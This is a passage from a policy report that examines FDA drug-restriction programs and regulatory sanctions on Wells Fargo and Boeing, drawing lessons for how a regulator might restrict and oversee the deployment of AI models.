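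*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, in the medical journal JAMA, 2019) is based on 4,877 pages of FDA documents obtained through a freedom of information request. In late 2015, the manufacturers submitted their own analysis of insurance records, in which 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) were not opioid-tolerant. A year later, they reported that 34.6% to 55.4% of patients were not tolerant, depending on the product.

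The two analyses defined tolerance differently, so these figures do not show that compliance got worse after the period Fleischman and colleagues studied. The manufacturers required at least seven continuous days of sufficient opioids immediately before the fentanyl prescription. Fleischman and colleagues accepted a sufficient average dose over any of several periods of up to 90 days, so a patient who had taken large doses and then stopped could still count as tolerant. Insurance records can also miss opioids that patients paid for themselves, and in 2017 the FDA asked the manufacturers to validate their method. Even so, compliance would look good only if error explained most of the manufacturers' figures.

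Ignorance does not seem to have been the main problem. In a survey a year after the program began, 87% of doctors and 86% of pharmacists knew that the drugs were unsafe for patients who were not tolerant. The surveys probably made the program look better than it was, since only about 6% of the doctors contacted over five years responded before the manufacturers closed each survey at around 300 answers. Even so, doctors admitted to knowingly using the drugs in unapproved ways. In the fourth year, 34% said they prescribed them for chronic pain unrelated to cancer, most often because the drugs worked well or quickly. Such prescribing is legal, and the FDA later said the program was not necessarily meant to prevent it, but the fact that doctors did it knowingly shows why more training might have changed little.

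### Why nobody removed the doctors who broke the rule

The manufacturers ran the program together and were responsible for policing it. They could warn, suspend or remove doctors who prescribed to patients without tolerance. Rollman and colleagues found that, over five years, the manufacturers reported no such prescriptions through their system for detecting breaches and no removals of doctors for inappropriate prescribing. Yet their analysis of insurance records had identified nearly 13,000 patients who should not have received the drugs. The detection system relied on sources such as calls to the program's call centre, and doctors are unlikely to report their own breaches.

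The manufacturers also earned money from every prescription they failed to stop. An AI developer that polices its paying customers has a similar conflict of interest. If the developer reports that nobody misused a restricted model, a regulator should ask how it looked for misuse before accepting the report.

The FDA responded slowly too. It received the 51% figure in December 2015, asked for more detail in November 2016 and concluded in December 2017 that the program was not meeting its overall goal. According to the FDA's *Transmucosal Immediate-Release Fentanyl (TIRF) Medicines* (2024), stricter rules followed in December 2020. Doctors now have to document the patient's tolerance with every outpatient prescription, pharmacies have to check for changes each time they dispense the drug, and every outpatient joins a registry.

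The manufacturers stopped production in September 2024, when fewer than 150 patients were still taking the drugs. The FDA had not asked them to stop. General caution about opioids may also have reduced use, so the small number of patients is not evidence that the new rules worked.

### Long-acting opioids and the 2020 review

The HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* (2020) examined the fentanyl program and a much larger one for long-acting opioids, such as slow-release oxycodone and morphine. The larger program began in 2012 and relied mainly on voluntary training. Manufacturers had to fund courses and meet targets for how many prescribers took them.

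| Assessment | Target | Prescribers trained | Share of target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third year | 80,000 | 37,512 | 47% |
| Fourth year | 160,000 | 66,881 | 42% |
| Fifth year | 192,000 | 88,316 | 46% |

The manufacturers said many other opioid courses had become available and prescribers could not tell which belonged to the REMS. Some prescribers who missed the official course may therefore have learned the same material elsewhere. In 2016 most of the FDA's outside advisers recommended making training compulsory. The agency refused because it feared this would burden health care and make it harder for patients to get pain relief.

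The program aimed to reduce addiction, overdoses and deaths, but the FDA could not tell whether it had done so, because prescribing and harm had begun to fall before the program started and other measures against the opioid crisis were under way. In 2018 the FDA replaced this goal with educating prescribers and other health workers, which is easier to measure but less directly tied to preventing overdoses.

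Poor data also weakened oversight of fentanyl. To show that patients were switching safely between products, the manufacturers submitted surveys of what doctors knew about switching instead of records of what happened to patients. An FDA analysis of 20 years of reports found that reported abuse of fast-acting fentanyl, adjusted for the number of prescriptions, increased after the program began. Greater attention to opioids may have produced some of those reports, so the analysis does not show that the program failed to prevent abuse, but it gave the FDA little reason to be confident that the program was working.

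Late reviews let the same faults recur in later assessments. The FDA aimed to review each assessment within six months, but it took about a year to review the third-year assessment for long-acting opioids. In July 2016, it told the manufacturers to find better data. Their next assessment was due five weeks later, so it repeated the methods that the FDA had just rejected. The FDA had not finished reviewing that assessment when the following one arrived in June 2017.

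The programs also pooled data from many companies. By 2017 the long-acting program covered 67 products from 33 manufacturers, and the fentanyl program covered nine products from eight. A shared program saves doctors from using a separate system for every brand, but it can hide one company's failure. When the FDA found evidence of unapproved fentanyl use, it could not tell whether a single product was responsible and had to ask for separate reports. The Pink Sheet's *Subsys Makes A Bad Impression On FDA REMS Panel Members* reports that prescriptions for Subsys had jumped while those for other fentanyl products were falling.

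The same problem could arise if AI developers reported through an industry body. Suppose ten developers handle equal numbers of dangerous requests, and nine of them wrongly answer 0.5% of theirs while the tenth wrongly answers 10%. The combined failure rate would be 1.45%, which might look acceptable even though one developer's safeguards failed 20 times as often as the others'. A shared system is still useful, provided the regulator receives each company's figures separately.

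Marketing undermined the training, because a company could pay for courses on cautious prescribing while its sales staff encouraged the opposite. The Inspector General noted court settlements over deceptive opioid advertising, and in May 2019 a federal jury convicted executives of the company that sold Subsys of bribing medical practitioners to prescribe it for unapproved uses.

The FDA could impose civil fines or declare a drug misbranded, which makes it illegal to sell, but it had not used these powers in either program. By September 2019 it had found no violations. It told the inspectors that the manufacturers had made a good-faith effort and that a program can miss its goals through no fault of theirs. The inspectors considered the penalties impractical for simple violations and warned that using them could cut off patients who needed the drugs. The same difficulty makes a regulator reluctant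 to ban a popular AI model.

The inspectors made four recommendations:

- use the new fentanyl registry to watch for unapproved uses and unsafe switches between products;
- require training for everyone who prescribes opioids;
- finish reviews on time and consult the FDA office that monitors drug advertising;
- seek a simpler power to fine companies that violate a REMS.

The FDA accepted the recommendations about the registry and the reviews but rejected compulsory training. It promised only a working group to study possible legislation on fines.

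### Monthly liver tests

Bosentan treats high blood pressure in the arteries of the lungs and can damage the liver. Its program required a liver test before treatment and every month after that. The doctor had to attest to the first test and the patient to the monthly ones. *Adherence to risk evaluation and mitigation strategies (REMS) requirements for monthly testing* (Blanchette, Nunes and colleagues, 2015) checked the insurance records of 742 patients who started the drug between 2001 and 2013.

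Only 70.5% of patients had a recorded test in the 90 days before their first supply. Among patients who received at least 12 supplies, between 53% and 64% had a recent test before any given refill. Across all patients, 29% had tests before fewer than half of their supplies. In 2006 doctors received a letter reminding them of the requirement, but recorded testing showed no improvement afterwards.

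The records may have missed tests at free clinics or in programs the manufacturer paid for, so true compliance was probably somewhat higher. But the researchers assumed that every hospital stay of two days or more included a test, and they could not see whether doctors read the results. In October 2012, the program added measures to improve testing, but the study ended too soon afterwards to judge them.

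A patient can sign a form in good faith agreeing to monthly tests and then miss one. An AI customer that promises to review its staff's use of a model every month could also let the reviews lapse. Putting an expiry date on the customer's access, like the one on a natalizumab patient's authorisation, would guard against this.

### When the FDA stopped enforcing its own rule

Checking compliance before supply creates a different risk, because a fault in the checking system can cut off everyone's supply. Clozapine treats schizophrenia in patients whom other drugs have not helped, but it can cause a severe shortage of the white blood cells that fight infection, so its REMS required regular blood counts. A new system, in effect from 15 November 2021, required pharmacists to get authorisation online or by telephone before dispensing the drug.

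Callers faced long waits, and some patients could not get clozapine, which can cause serious complications if stopped suddenly. By 22 November the FDA had announced that pharmacists could dispense the drug without authorisation, according to *FDA temporarily suspends certain clozapine REMS program* (2021), a notice from NCPA, an association of community pharmacists. A year later, according to SMI Adviser, an information service on serious mental illness, the FDA also let hospitals give more than a week's supply to departing patients whose blood was tested less than once a week.

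The FDA called the suspension temporary, but it lasted until the agency dropped the whole program in February 2025. The FDA never fully enforced the clozapine REMS (Sutter, 2025, *US FDA Never Fully Enforced The Clozapine REMS. Now's It's Not Needed*). For more than three years, the rules required a check that the FDA had told pharmacists they could ignore.

Suspending the authorisations was reasonable because the new system risked immediate harm to patients to prevent a rare one. The mistake was to switch everyone to an untested system at once. A regulator that orders an AI developer to verify users should require a trial first and decide in advance what happens if verification fails. For example, users the developer had already checked could keep their access for a month while new applicants waited.

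### The prosecution of Aegerion

Aegerion, a Massachusetts drug company, is one sponsor that did face penalties. Its drug Juxtapid treats a rare inherited disorder that causes extremely high cholesterol. Because Juxtapid can damage the liver, its REMS limited the drug to patients whose diagnosis was consistent with that disorder and required Aegerion to teach doctors about the risk.

According to the FDA's *Criminal and civil actions filed against Aegerion Pharmaceuticals Inc*, the company defined the disorder its drug treats as vaguely as possible so that it could sell to more people. It then sent the FDA a misleading assessment that did not disclose the looser definition. An AI developer under a sanction could similarly stretch the term "security professional" to cover anyone who works with computers. The order restricting its model should therefore define who qualifies, and an outside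 auditor should check a sample of approved users.

In September 2017 Aegerion agreed to plead guilty to two misdemeanours for selling a misbranded drug, partly because it had not followed the REMS. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Drug Maker Aegerion Agrees to Plead Guilty* sets out the penalties:

- a criminal fine and forfeiture of $7.2 million;
- a civil settlement of $28.8 million over false claims to government health programs;
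- a permanent injunction, which also bound a senior vice president;
- a five-year agreement that required independent reviews and personal certifications from executives and board members.

The company also admitted conspiring to obtain patients' health information without their permission, and prosecutors deferred that charge on condition that it improved its compliance.

The case shows that breaking a REMS can have serious consequences, but it is weak evidence that the FDA's routine oversight works. Three former employees brought the civil lawsuit in 2013 under a law that rewards whistleblowers and received $4.7 million. The conduct behind the criminal charges continued until December 2015. Four-fifths of the money came from the false-claims settlement, which was possible because public programs had paid for the drug. A government that had bought nothing from an AI developer could not bring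 such a claim.

The official announcements also included no new limit on who could take Juxtapid. The government punished the company with payments and supervision, and kept the existing restriction as a precaution for patients. The case therefore does not test whether narrowing a product's market works as a punishment.

### Checks at the point of supply and promises made beforehand

Comparing fentanyl, bosentan and clozapine cannot show that the method of enforcement explains compliance, because the drugs differ in too many other ways. The evidence from Spain is better, because authorities there tried advice and then stricter checks on the same fast-acting fentanyl products.

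In the Spanish province of Santa Cruz de Tenerife, a national warning in 2018 had little effect on the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl. In April 2019 the regional government changed its electronic prescribing system so that doctors had to link each new prescription for the drug to an approved use. From July 2021, the national health service also had to validate new treatments before a pharmacy could supply them. *Changes in the consumption of immediate-release fentanyl between 2018 and 2022* (Pozuelo, Abdala-Kuri and colleagues, 2026) found that consumption declined after each of these changes. It fell by 55% over the whole period, compared with 34% nationally.

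The study measured supplies to pharmacies but not the reasons for prescriptions, so some of the use that stopped may have been appropriate. Some doctors may also have falsely entered an approved use. Still, cancer deaths in the province stayed almost level, so fewer patients with advanced cancer is unlikely to be the explanation for the decline.

Stricter checks also have to continue if their effect is to last. In late 2017, pharmacists in the Valencia region reviewed prescriptions of immediate-release fentanyl for pain unrelated to cancer. Doctors who wanted to continue the treatment had to complete extra forms and obtain the patient's informed consent. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* (García-Sempere, Hurtado and colleagues, 2022) found that these prescriptions fell by about 25 a week during the six-week review, then gradually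 recovered. The national warning letter, sent less than three months after the review ended, had no visible benefit.

The different kinds of rule have close equivalents in AI:

| How the rule works | Drug example | AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary training | Courses on long-acting opioids | The developer offers customers a course on safe use. |
| A signed promise | Monthly liver tests for bosentan | A customer ticks a box to say that it owns the network it will test. |
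| A check of enrolment at supply | Fast-acting fentanyl before December 2020 | An identity check unlocks the restricted abilities for any purpose. |
| A check of the safety condition at supply | Fast-acting fentanyl since December 2020 | The system confirms that the customer controls the network before each test. |

The early fentanyl program shows that a check at the point of supply is not enough by itself. Pharmacies could confirm that the doctor and patient had enrolled, but enrolment did not guarantee that the patient was opioid-tolerant. Verified access to an AI model has the same weakness unless a safety classifier also checks each request.

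Training and promises are still useful where no technical check exists, and for customers who want to comply but don't know how. A signed promise also makes it easier to punish someone who breaks it, if someone checks for breaches.

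## What do REMS restrictions cost, and what happens when they prove unnecessary?

REMS restrictions take up patients' time, reduce their privacy and sometimes keep them from getting treatment. They also create paperwork, which is hardest for small medical practices to handle. The FDA ended the programs for clozapine and rosiglitazone after deciding the programs were no longer needed. Patients had put up with clozapine's program for decades because no other drug can replace it. The number of new patients taking rosiglitazone, a diabetes drug with several competitors, fell almost to zero and never recovered.

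### The burden on patients and doctors

For *Patient and Caregiver Experiences With and Perceptions of Risk Evaluation and Mitigation* (2022), Sarpatwari, Brown and colleagues interviewed 63 people about natalizumab and three other tightly restricted drugs. Thirty-four of them had struggled to get the drug for reasons unrelated to insurance. One natalizumab patient could not get infusions without changing doctors, because the patient's doctor had not joined the program. A patient taking riociguat, for high blood pressure in the lungs, spent almost a month on forms and on finding a certified pharmacist. Sodium oxybate comes by mail and an adult has to sign for it, which is awkward for people with jobs, although one patient loved the home delivery.

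Of the 63 patients, 54 said that the program either had no effect on their decision to take the drug or made them more comfortable with it. But some of this comfort came from a misunderstanding. Eleven patients expected the manufacturer to use their data to look after them personally, for instance by resolving side effects, and no manufacturer did this.

Thirty-six of the 63 were worried about privacy. To get vigabatrin, an epilepsy drug, patients had to let their doctors and insurers send medical information to the manufacturer, and some suspected that companies wanted such data for marketing. Another 16 were glad to share their data because it might help future patients. An AI developer ordered to verify its users would collect identity documents and descriptions of sensitive work, which its sales staff would also find useful. Sarpatwari and colleagues recommend banning marketing use, limiting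 how long companies keep the data and having outside organisations run the programs, and all three measures would suit verified access to AI.

The interviews probably miss the worst cases, because everyone in the study had obtained the drug for themselves or for someone in their care. The study left out patients who gave up on the forms or whose doctors never offered the drug. An AI regulator that surveyed only approved users would make the same mistake, so it should also ask developers how many applicants did not finish applying.

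The 31 doctors whom Sarpatwari and colleagues interviewed disagreed about how burdensome the paperwork was. One said the natalizumab forms took 60 seconds, while another said vigabatrin's doubled the work. Some resented entering orders twice because the program did not connect to their electronic records. A few welcomed the discipline, and a riociguat prescriber admitted that without the monthly check, the practice "probably would be a little slacker".

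Paperwork also affects which doctors prescribe a drug. A gastroenterologist at a teaching hospital said that an average colleague might refuse to join natalizumab's program and send the patient to a university clinic instead. Patients may get more expert care there, but they may also have to travel further. A neurologist thought it might be a good thing that the hassle discouraged some sleep doctors from prescribing sodium oxybate. But paperwork favors doctors who have office staff, and they are not always the most skilled. A long application for access to an AI model would likewise be routine for a bank with a compliance department, but might discourage an independent researcher who finds flaws in free software.

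### Isotretinoin and unequal interruptions

The same rule can also burden some patients more than others. Under iPLEDGE, the isotretinoin program, women who can become pregnant have seven days after each monthly pregnancy test to complete the steps required to get the drug, while other patients have 30 days.

Charrow, Xia and colleagues (2019), in *Differences in isotretinoin start, interruption, and early termination across race and sex*, examined the records of 418 acne patients treated in and around Boston from 2008 to 2016. They matched each non-white patient with a white patient of the same sex and about the same age. Among non-white patients, 12.0% interrupted treatment for at least four weeks, compared with 4.8% of white patients. Non-white patients also ended treatment early more often (43.5% against 30.1%). Delays in starting affected 9.1% of each group, although the paper's conclusion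 refers to a racial difference there too.

iPLEDGE plausibly caused many of the interruptions. The 35 patients whose treatment stopped and resumed gave 19 reasons connected with the program, such as missed appointments or tests, missed collection windows and trouble with the website, though some patients gave more than one reason. The evidence that iPLEDGE caused patients to end treatment early is much weaker. Of the 154 patients who ended early, only two did so because of a missed window, and none because of the website. More than half stopped coming or left no known reason.

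The study does not break these reasons down by race, and it has no comparison group treated outside iPLEDGE. Non-white patients were also about three times as likely to have public insurance, so income or working hours may explain part of the gap.

Charrow and colleagues expected women to fare worse than men because the rules for women are stricter. They report only one outcome by sex, the share of patients who did not reach the recommended total dose:

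| | White patients | Non-white patients |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 16.7% | 35.0% |
| Men | 34.2% | 42.2% |

Women reached the dose more often than men, so these figures do not support the expectation. The racial gap was wider among women, which would fit the idea that stricter rules are hardest on people who already have trouble keeping appointments, but the numbers are too small to show whether that idea is right. An AI regulator could look for similar gaps by requiring developers to report how many small businesses, foreign researchers and members of other groups lose verified access at each renewal.

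### Why the FDA ended the clozapine program

By 2024 the clozapine program had enrolled more than 35,000 prescribers, 27,000 pharmacies and 149,000 patients, according to the FDA's (2024) briefing for its outside advisers. Psychiatric Times reports that in a survey described at the advisers' meeting, 60% of prescribers said the safety requirements had often delayed their patients' medicine. Patients who miss doses may have to restart at a low dose and build up again, and some end up in hospital.

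These delays happened even though the FDA was not fully enforcing the program. In its briefing, the agency first estimated that full enforcement could have delayed or withheld treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. The FDA (2024) then replaced this estimate with a count of the 64,208 patients who had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. Some of them could have completed the missing step in time, so the count does not show how many would have gone without the drug under full enforcement.

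On 19 November 2024, FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that doctors no longer needed to record blood counts in clozapine's REMS program, or pharmacies to verify them, for patients to use the drug safely. They also voted 14 to 1 that the program no longer needed to train health workers, according to the FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024).

Most of them thought the paperwork kept patients from the drug without adding much safety, and pointed out that doctors monitor other dangerous drugs without such a system. Several thought the program's focus on white blood cells could distract doctors from clozapine's other dangers, including severe constipation and inflammation of the heart. Some expected a few doctors to test less often once the program ended, but accepted this because untreated schizophrenia is also dangerous. The dissenter on the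 first question wanted to keep a simpler check for the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest.

The FDA announced in February 2025 that it no longer expected anyone to take part in the clozapine program, and removed the program on 13 June. It judged that doctors understand the danger much better than they did in 1989, when clozapine was approved, so the warnings on the label are now enough. The FDA (2025) still tells doctors to test patients' blood, and warns that the risk never falls to zero.

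Low injury rates alone could not have justified that decision. *Risk of neutropenia-related hospitalisation among clozapine initiators* (Sarpatwari, Mahesri and colleagues, 2026) compared 16,873 patients starting clozapine with the same number starting olanzapine, another antipsychotic. Within six months, 12 clozapine patients, about one in 1,400, went to hospital because of low white blood cell counts. The rate was 12 times that for olanzapine, although with so few cases the true ratio could be anywhere from about 2 to 94. But testing was compulsory for the clozapine patients, so the low number may mean that the danger is small or that the tests caught it early. A regulator that saw few attacks involving a restricted AI model would have the same difficulty telling whether the model posed little danger or the restrictions were working.

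Data on when injuries occur can help more. *Clozapine-Associated Neutropenia among People on Clozapine in Japan* found that serious neutropenia was about 15 times rarer in the third year of treatment than in the first. This supports the dissenter's idea of concentrating checks at the start, but not ending monitoring altogether.

### Clozapine since 2025

Early figures on clozapine use are encouraging but based on a small number of patients. Preusch, Hill and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of 2025 REMS discontinuation on clozapine prescribing*, studied electronic records of adults with schizophrenia or a closely related disorder. New prescriptions were steady before the February announcement and rose gradually afterwards, with the average monthly rate increasing from 9.9 to 15.0 per 10,000 patients.

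Yet the average number of people starting clozapine each month fell, from 154 to 140. The rate rose only because the number of patients in the records who could have started it shrank by about a third. If the patients who disappeared from the records were mostly unlikely to need clozapine, the rate would have risen even without any change in prescribing. The study had no comparison drug that could rule this out, and it missed many state psychiatric hospitals, where patients often begin clozapine, so it is too early to say that ending the program improved access.

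*Clozapine Remains Underused After REMS Elimination* (Rubio, 2026), a psychiatrist's interview, suggests that prescribing clozapine has become easier but has not changed fundamentally. Rubio says this is because American clinics cannot bill for much of the work of checking blood tests and arranging specialist care. In a survey cited by Preusch and colleagues, only about a fifth of 155 psychiatric nurses with advanced training said they were likely to prescribe clozapine now that the program had ended.

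The shortfall is probably too large for paperwork alone to explain. According to FDA slides from the 2024 meeting, 148,000 people received clozapine from outpatient pharmacies in 2023, while 814,000 to 1.2 million Americans had schizophrenia that other drugs did not control. Even if every clozapine patient was in that group, at least four in five of the people who might benefit were not getting the drug.

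The effect on safety is still unknown. Preusch and colleagues counted prescriptions, not infections or deaths, so their study cannot show whether less frequent testing by doctors has harmed patients.

### Rosiglitazone's lost patients

In May 2007 an analysis of 42 trials found that rosiglitazone raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. *Lay media reporting of rosiglitazone risk* (Rabi, Lewin and colleagues, 2009) found 156 articles in a search of the press from mid-May to the end of August. In July, FDA advisers voted 20 to 3 that the evidence pointed to a higher risk, according to *Thiazolidinediones*, a review of rosiglitazone's drug class. By the end of the year rosiglitazone carried the FDA's most serious type of warning.

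The FDA did not decide to restrict access to rosiglitazone until September 2010. Patients who were doing well on the drug could continue. New patients could have it only if other drugs had failed and they did not want pioglitazone, the most similar drug. The agency lifted these limits in November 2013.

*Implications of Removing Rosiglitazone's Black Box Warning and Restricted Access Program* (2019) followed these events in the insurance records of 630,977 people who were starting rosiglitazone, pioglitazone or a DPP-4 inhibitor (a newer type of diabetes drug).

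| Period | Events | Rosiglitazone's share of these new users |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Heart-risk study, press coverage, FDA warning | Fell from 39.1% to 8.0% |
| 2010 | More safety evidence; FDA announces access limits | Fell from 7.6% to 1.0% |
| 2011 to 2013 | Access limits take effect | Below 1% |
| After November 2013 | FDA lifts the limits | Still below 1% |

Publicity and warnings caused most of rosiglitazone's decline. Its share fell by 38 percentage points, 31 of them in 2007, three years before the FDA decided to restrict it. Use also fell sharply in Europe and in two Canadian provinces after the heart-risk study, according to *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada*, research that the drug's maker, GlaxoSmithKline, had promised to the Canadian regulator. Competition may explain part of the American drop, because the first DPP-4 inhibitor arrived in late 2006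 and would have reduced rosiglitazone's share somewhat even if doctors had prescribed rosiglitazone as often as before.

In the second fall, the number of Americans taking rosiglitazone halved between January and October 2010, from 235,500 to about 119,000, but ordinary pharmacies could sell it until November 2011, according to the FDA (2011). The practical barriers therefore cannot have caused that drop. The announcement of the restriction may have contributed, along with the new safety evidence. Once in force, the restriction may also have kept use from recovering by giving doctors two more years to get used to other drugs, but no study has separated that effect from that of the drug's bad reputation.

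New patients mostly went to the DPP-4 inhibitors, whose share rose from about 45% in 2009 to more than 80% from 2012. Pioglitazone's share fell from 46.4% in early 2010 to 14.8% by the end of 2011, although it might have been expected to gain. The FDA's 2011 warning that pioglitazone might raise the risk of bladder cancer probably explains some of the fall. The figures are not based on tracking individual patients and exclude those who chose other types of treatment, so they cannot show whether the switch made people safer.

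The restriction now looks unnecessary, and there were already signs of this when the FDA imposed it. In 2009, a long trial called RECORD had found no increase in heart attacks. Researchers at Duke University later re-examined the trial's data at the FDA's request and confirmed the result, according to GlaxoSmithKline's updated Canadian analysis. An earlier re-examination might have prevented the access limits, though it could not have undone the publicity of 2007.

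The effects of a restriction on an AI model could outlast the restriction itself for the same reason. Customers can change models much faster than patients change drugs, and a company that has rebuilt its software around a competitor's model may not return. In the worked example above, a restriction costs the developer $400 million. If a quarter of its customers never came back, the cost could be several times higher. That would strengthen deterrence, but it would also make a mistaken restriction very hard to undo and give the developer less reason to meet the exit condition. The regulator can reduce this problem by announcing the end of a restriction as prominently as its start, and by stating whether the developer fixed a fault or the regulator was wrong about the danger.

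### Generic rivals and the CREATES Act

Safety restrictions can also protect the company they are supposed to control. To sell a generic copy of a drug, a company must test the copy against samples of the original, which it can normally buy from a wholesaler. Under a restricted program, wholesalers may supply only certified pharmacies, so the generic company has to ask the manufacturer, its future competitor. Some manufacturers refused, citing safety. In 2014 the generic company Mylan sued Celgene, alleging that Celgene had used the safety programs for thalidomide and lenalidomide to withhold samples. The companies settled in 2019.

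Manufacturers could also delay rivals by dragging out negotiations over the safety program that the law generally required a brand-name drug and its generics to share. The REMS law already prohibited companies from using the restrictions to block or delay generic drugs, but it gave generic companies no simple way to enforce that prohibition.

Congress passed the CREATES Act in December 2019, which lets a generic company sue a manufacturer that won't sell it enough samples of a drug on reasonable commercial terms. If the drug has restrictions under a REMS, the generic company must first get the FDA's authorisation by showing that it will handle the drug safely. The manufacturer then has 31 days to deliver. If the manufacturer has no legitimate reason for refusing, a court can order the sale and make it pay legal costs, plus a penalty of up to its entire revenue from the drug during the delay.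 This is a better deterrent than a fixed fine because the maximum penalty grows with what the manufacturer earns by stalling.

The Act also lets a generic company run a separate safety program if it is comparable to the original. This removes the manufacturer's power to delay, but doctors and pharmacies may then have to deal with several systems. Merging programs can also disrupt care. According to the FDA's briefing, the change from six clozapine programs to one in 2015 caused faults and delays much like those of 2021.

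### Who should pay for an AI restriction?

AI developers could similarly use a restriction against competitors. A developer ordered to serve only verified customers could reject a start-up that builds competing products on its model, or a researcher who has published embarrassing test results, and blame the order. A regulator could borrow from the CREATES Act by letting rejected applicants prove their credentials to an independent body. The developer would then have a fixed time to grant access or justify its refusal.

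Fixed costs also favour large firms. If identity checks, classifiers and audits cost $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion, but 20% for one that earns $100 million. If the regulator imposed these requirements as a precaution on every model with a certain ability, small developers might leave the market. Exempting them would be risky because a small company's model can be just as dangerous. A shared verification service would be safer, provided the largest developers did not control who could join.

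A sanction should fall on the developer that broke the rules, but restricting deployment also harms its customers, who lose time, privacy and useful answers when, for example, they must verify their identity or a safety classifier blocks harmless requests. Sarpatwari and colleagues suggest that drug manufacturers could pay doctors for the reporting that a REMS requires, as long as the payments are too small to encourage prescribing. An AI regulator could go further and make the offending developer pay for its customers' identity checks and refund them for abilities they can no longer use. Refunds would not help a hospital that needs a blocked ability to defend its network, so the regulator would also need a quick way to grant exceptions.

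## What happened when other regulators used partial restrictions to punish companies?

American regulators have restricted a bank, an aircraft maker, a robotaxi company and a pharmacy chain for misconduct or poor management. REMS are not a response to such failures, so these cases are closer to the sanctions an AI regulator might impose. The bank and the aircraft maker slowly satisfied their regulators, but each restriction came with closer supervision, and nobody has separated the effects of the restrictions from those of the supervision.

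### Wells Fargo's asset cap

In 2016 a scandal broke at Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, whose staff had opened accounts customers had not asked for. Two regulators issued orders against the bank that September. On 2 February 2018 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, went further by barring the bank from growing. According to the Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018), the bank had pursued growth without managing its main risks and had not properly reported serious failures to its directors. The bank also agreed to replace four directors that year.

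The cap held Wells Fargo's total assets, including its loans and investments, at their level at the end of 2017, which was $1.95 trillion according to *Fed orders Wells Fargo to halt growth over compliance issues* (Schroeder and LaCapra, 2018). The bank could still take deposits and lend. Under the Federal Reserve's *Order to Cease and Desist* (2018), the cap applied to the average of two consecutive quarters, so if Wells Fargo held $1.93 trillion in one quarter, it could hold $1.97 trillion in the next.

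To end the cap, Wells Fargo had to:

- submit plans for stronger oversight by its board and better control of risk, which the Federal Reserve had to accept;
- put those plans into practice;
- complete a review by outside experts to the Federal Reserve's satisfaction.

The Federal Reserve could add restrictions if progress was too slow. The bank had 60 days to submit its plans, and the outside review was due by 30 September 2018. The cap could have ended within a year on that timetable, but it lasted seven years and four months, until 3 June 2025.

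The Federal Reserve (2025) removed the cap after checking the outside experts' work and making its own assessment, but kept the rest of the order. A second outside review then had to establish whether the improvements worked and would last. The Federal Reserve (2026) ended the order on 5 March 2026, nine months after lifting the cap, which was the most expensive part of the sanction.

### What the cap did to lending and conduct

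Schroeder and LaCapra reported that Wells Fargo estimated the cap would reduce its 2018 profit by $300 million to $400 million. If the annual loss had stayed the same, the total by June 2025 would have been between $2.2 billion and $2.9 billion. The actual total was probably higher, because rivals kept growing and inflation tightened the cap. Consumer prices rose by more than a quarter over the period, so the $1.95 trillion limit was worth at least a fifth less in real terms by the end.

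The bank planned to make room under the cap by reducing business such as corporate deposits, although the scandal had concerned ordinary customers' accounts. A limit on total size lets a company choose what to cut, and it will tend to cut the least profitable business rather than the most harmful. An AI developer with a cap on total requests might turn away free users and keep its best-paying customers' agents running.

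The cap also got in the way of lending that the government wanted. In April 2020, during the pandemic, the Federal Reserve's *Amendment of Consent Order* (2020) let the bank exclude emergency loans to small businesses from the calculation, even though it had not yet met the conditions for having the cap lifted. The bank had to give its fees from these loans to the US Treasury or to a non-profit organisation supporting small businesses, so it did not profit from the exception. A regulator could similarly let a developer supply a restricted AI model to a hospital that needs it, without letting the developer keep the revenue.

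The need for this exception shows that the cap could limit lending. It doesn't show how much lending the country lost, because a business turned away by Wells Fargo could often borrow from another bank. To estimate the loss, researchers would have to compare towns where Wells Fargo had made most of the loans with similar towns where it had made few, before and after 2018.

The cap's effect on the bank's conduct is harder to judge. In a letter to the Federal Reserve, House Financial Services Committee Democrats listed penalties imposed on Wells Fargo after the cap began, including a $35 million fine for failing to act in the best interest of investment clients. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued another order in December 2022 (CFPB, 2022), but Wells Fargo (2022) said most of the matters settled by that order were several years old. Regulators often impose penalties long after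 the conduct they punish, so counting penalties year by year would make the cap look less effective than it was.

The Federal Reserve's judgment is better evidence that the bank improved, since the agency withheld its approval for seven years, but it does not show that the cap caused the improvement. Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, credited focused management, strong oversight by the bank's directors and strict supervision, according to Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo* (2025). The cap probably gave managers a reason to finish the work, because every year of delay cost them money. Wells Fargo (2025) gave employees a special award when the cap was removed. But the cap was meant to speed up the repairs, and they still took seven years, so either they were very difficult or the bank could bear the cost of the cap.

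### Boeing's production limit

On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew off a new Boeing 737 MAX 9 during an Alaska Airlines flight. Four key bolts were missing, according to Reuters' *Boeing wins FAA approval to hike 737 MAX production to 42 planes* (2025). The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with two restrictions that worked very differently.

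The next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft of the same type as a precaution, because they might share the defect. On 24 January the FAA (2024) approved an inspection and repair procedure, and each aircraft could fly again once it had passed. Boeing did not have to improve its manufacturing for the grounding to end.

Also on 24 January, the FAA refused to let Boeing increase production of the 737 MAX or open new production lines for it until the company had resolved its quality problems. The FAA's announcement gave no number, but the limit was 38 planes a month. Boeing could keep building and selling aircraft, and airlines could keep flying the ones they had.

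The limit was partly a sanction. The FAA's *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024) lists it among the steps the agency had taken to hold Boeing accountable for poor production quality. But the FAA imposed the limit before establishing a breach. It had opened its investigation on 11 January, and it did not report the results of its six-week audit until March. The audit found multiple alleged failures by Boeing and its supplier Spirit AeroSystems to follow quality rules.

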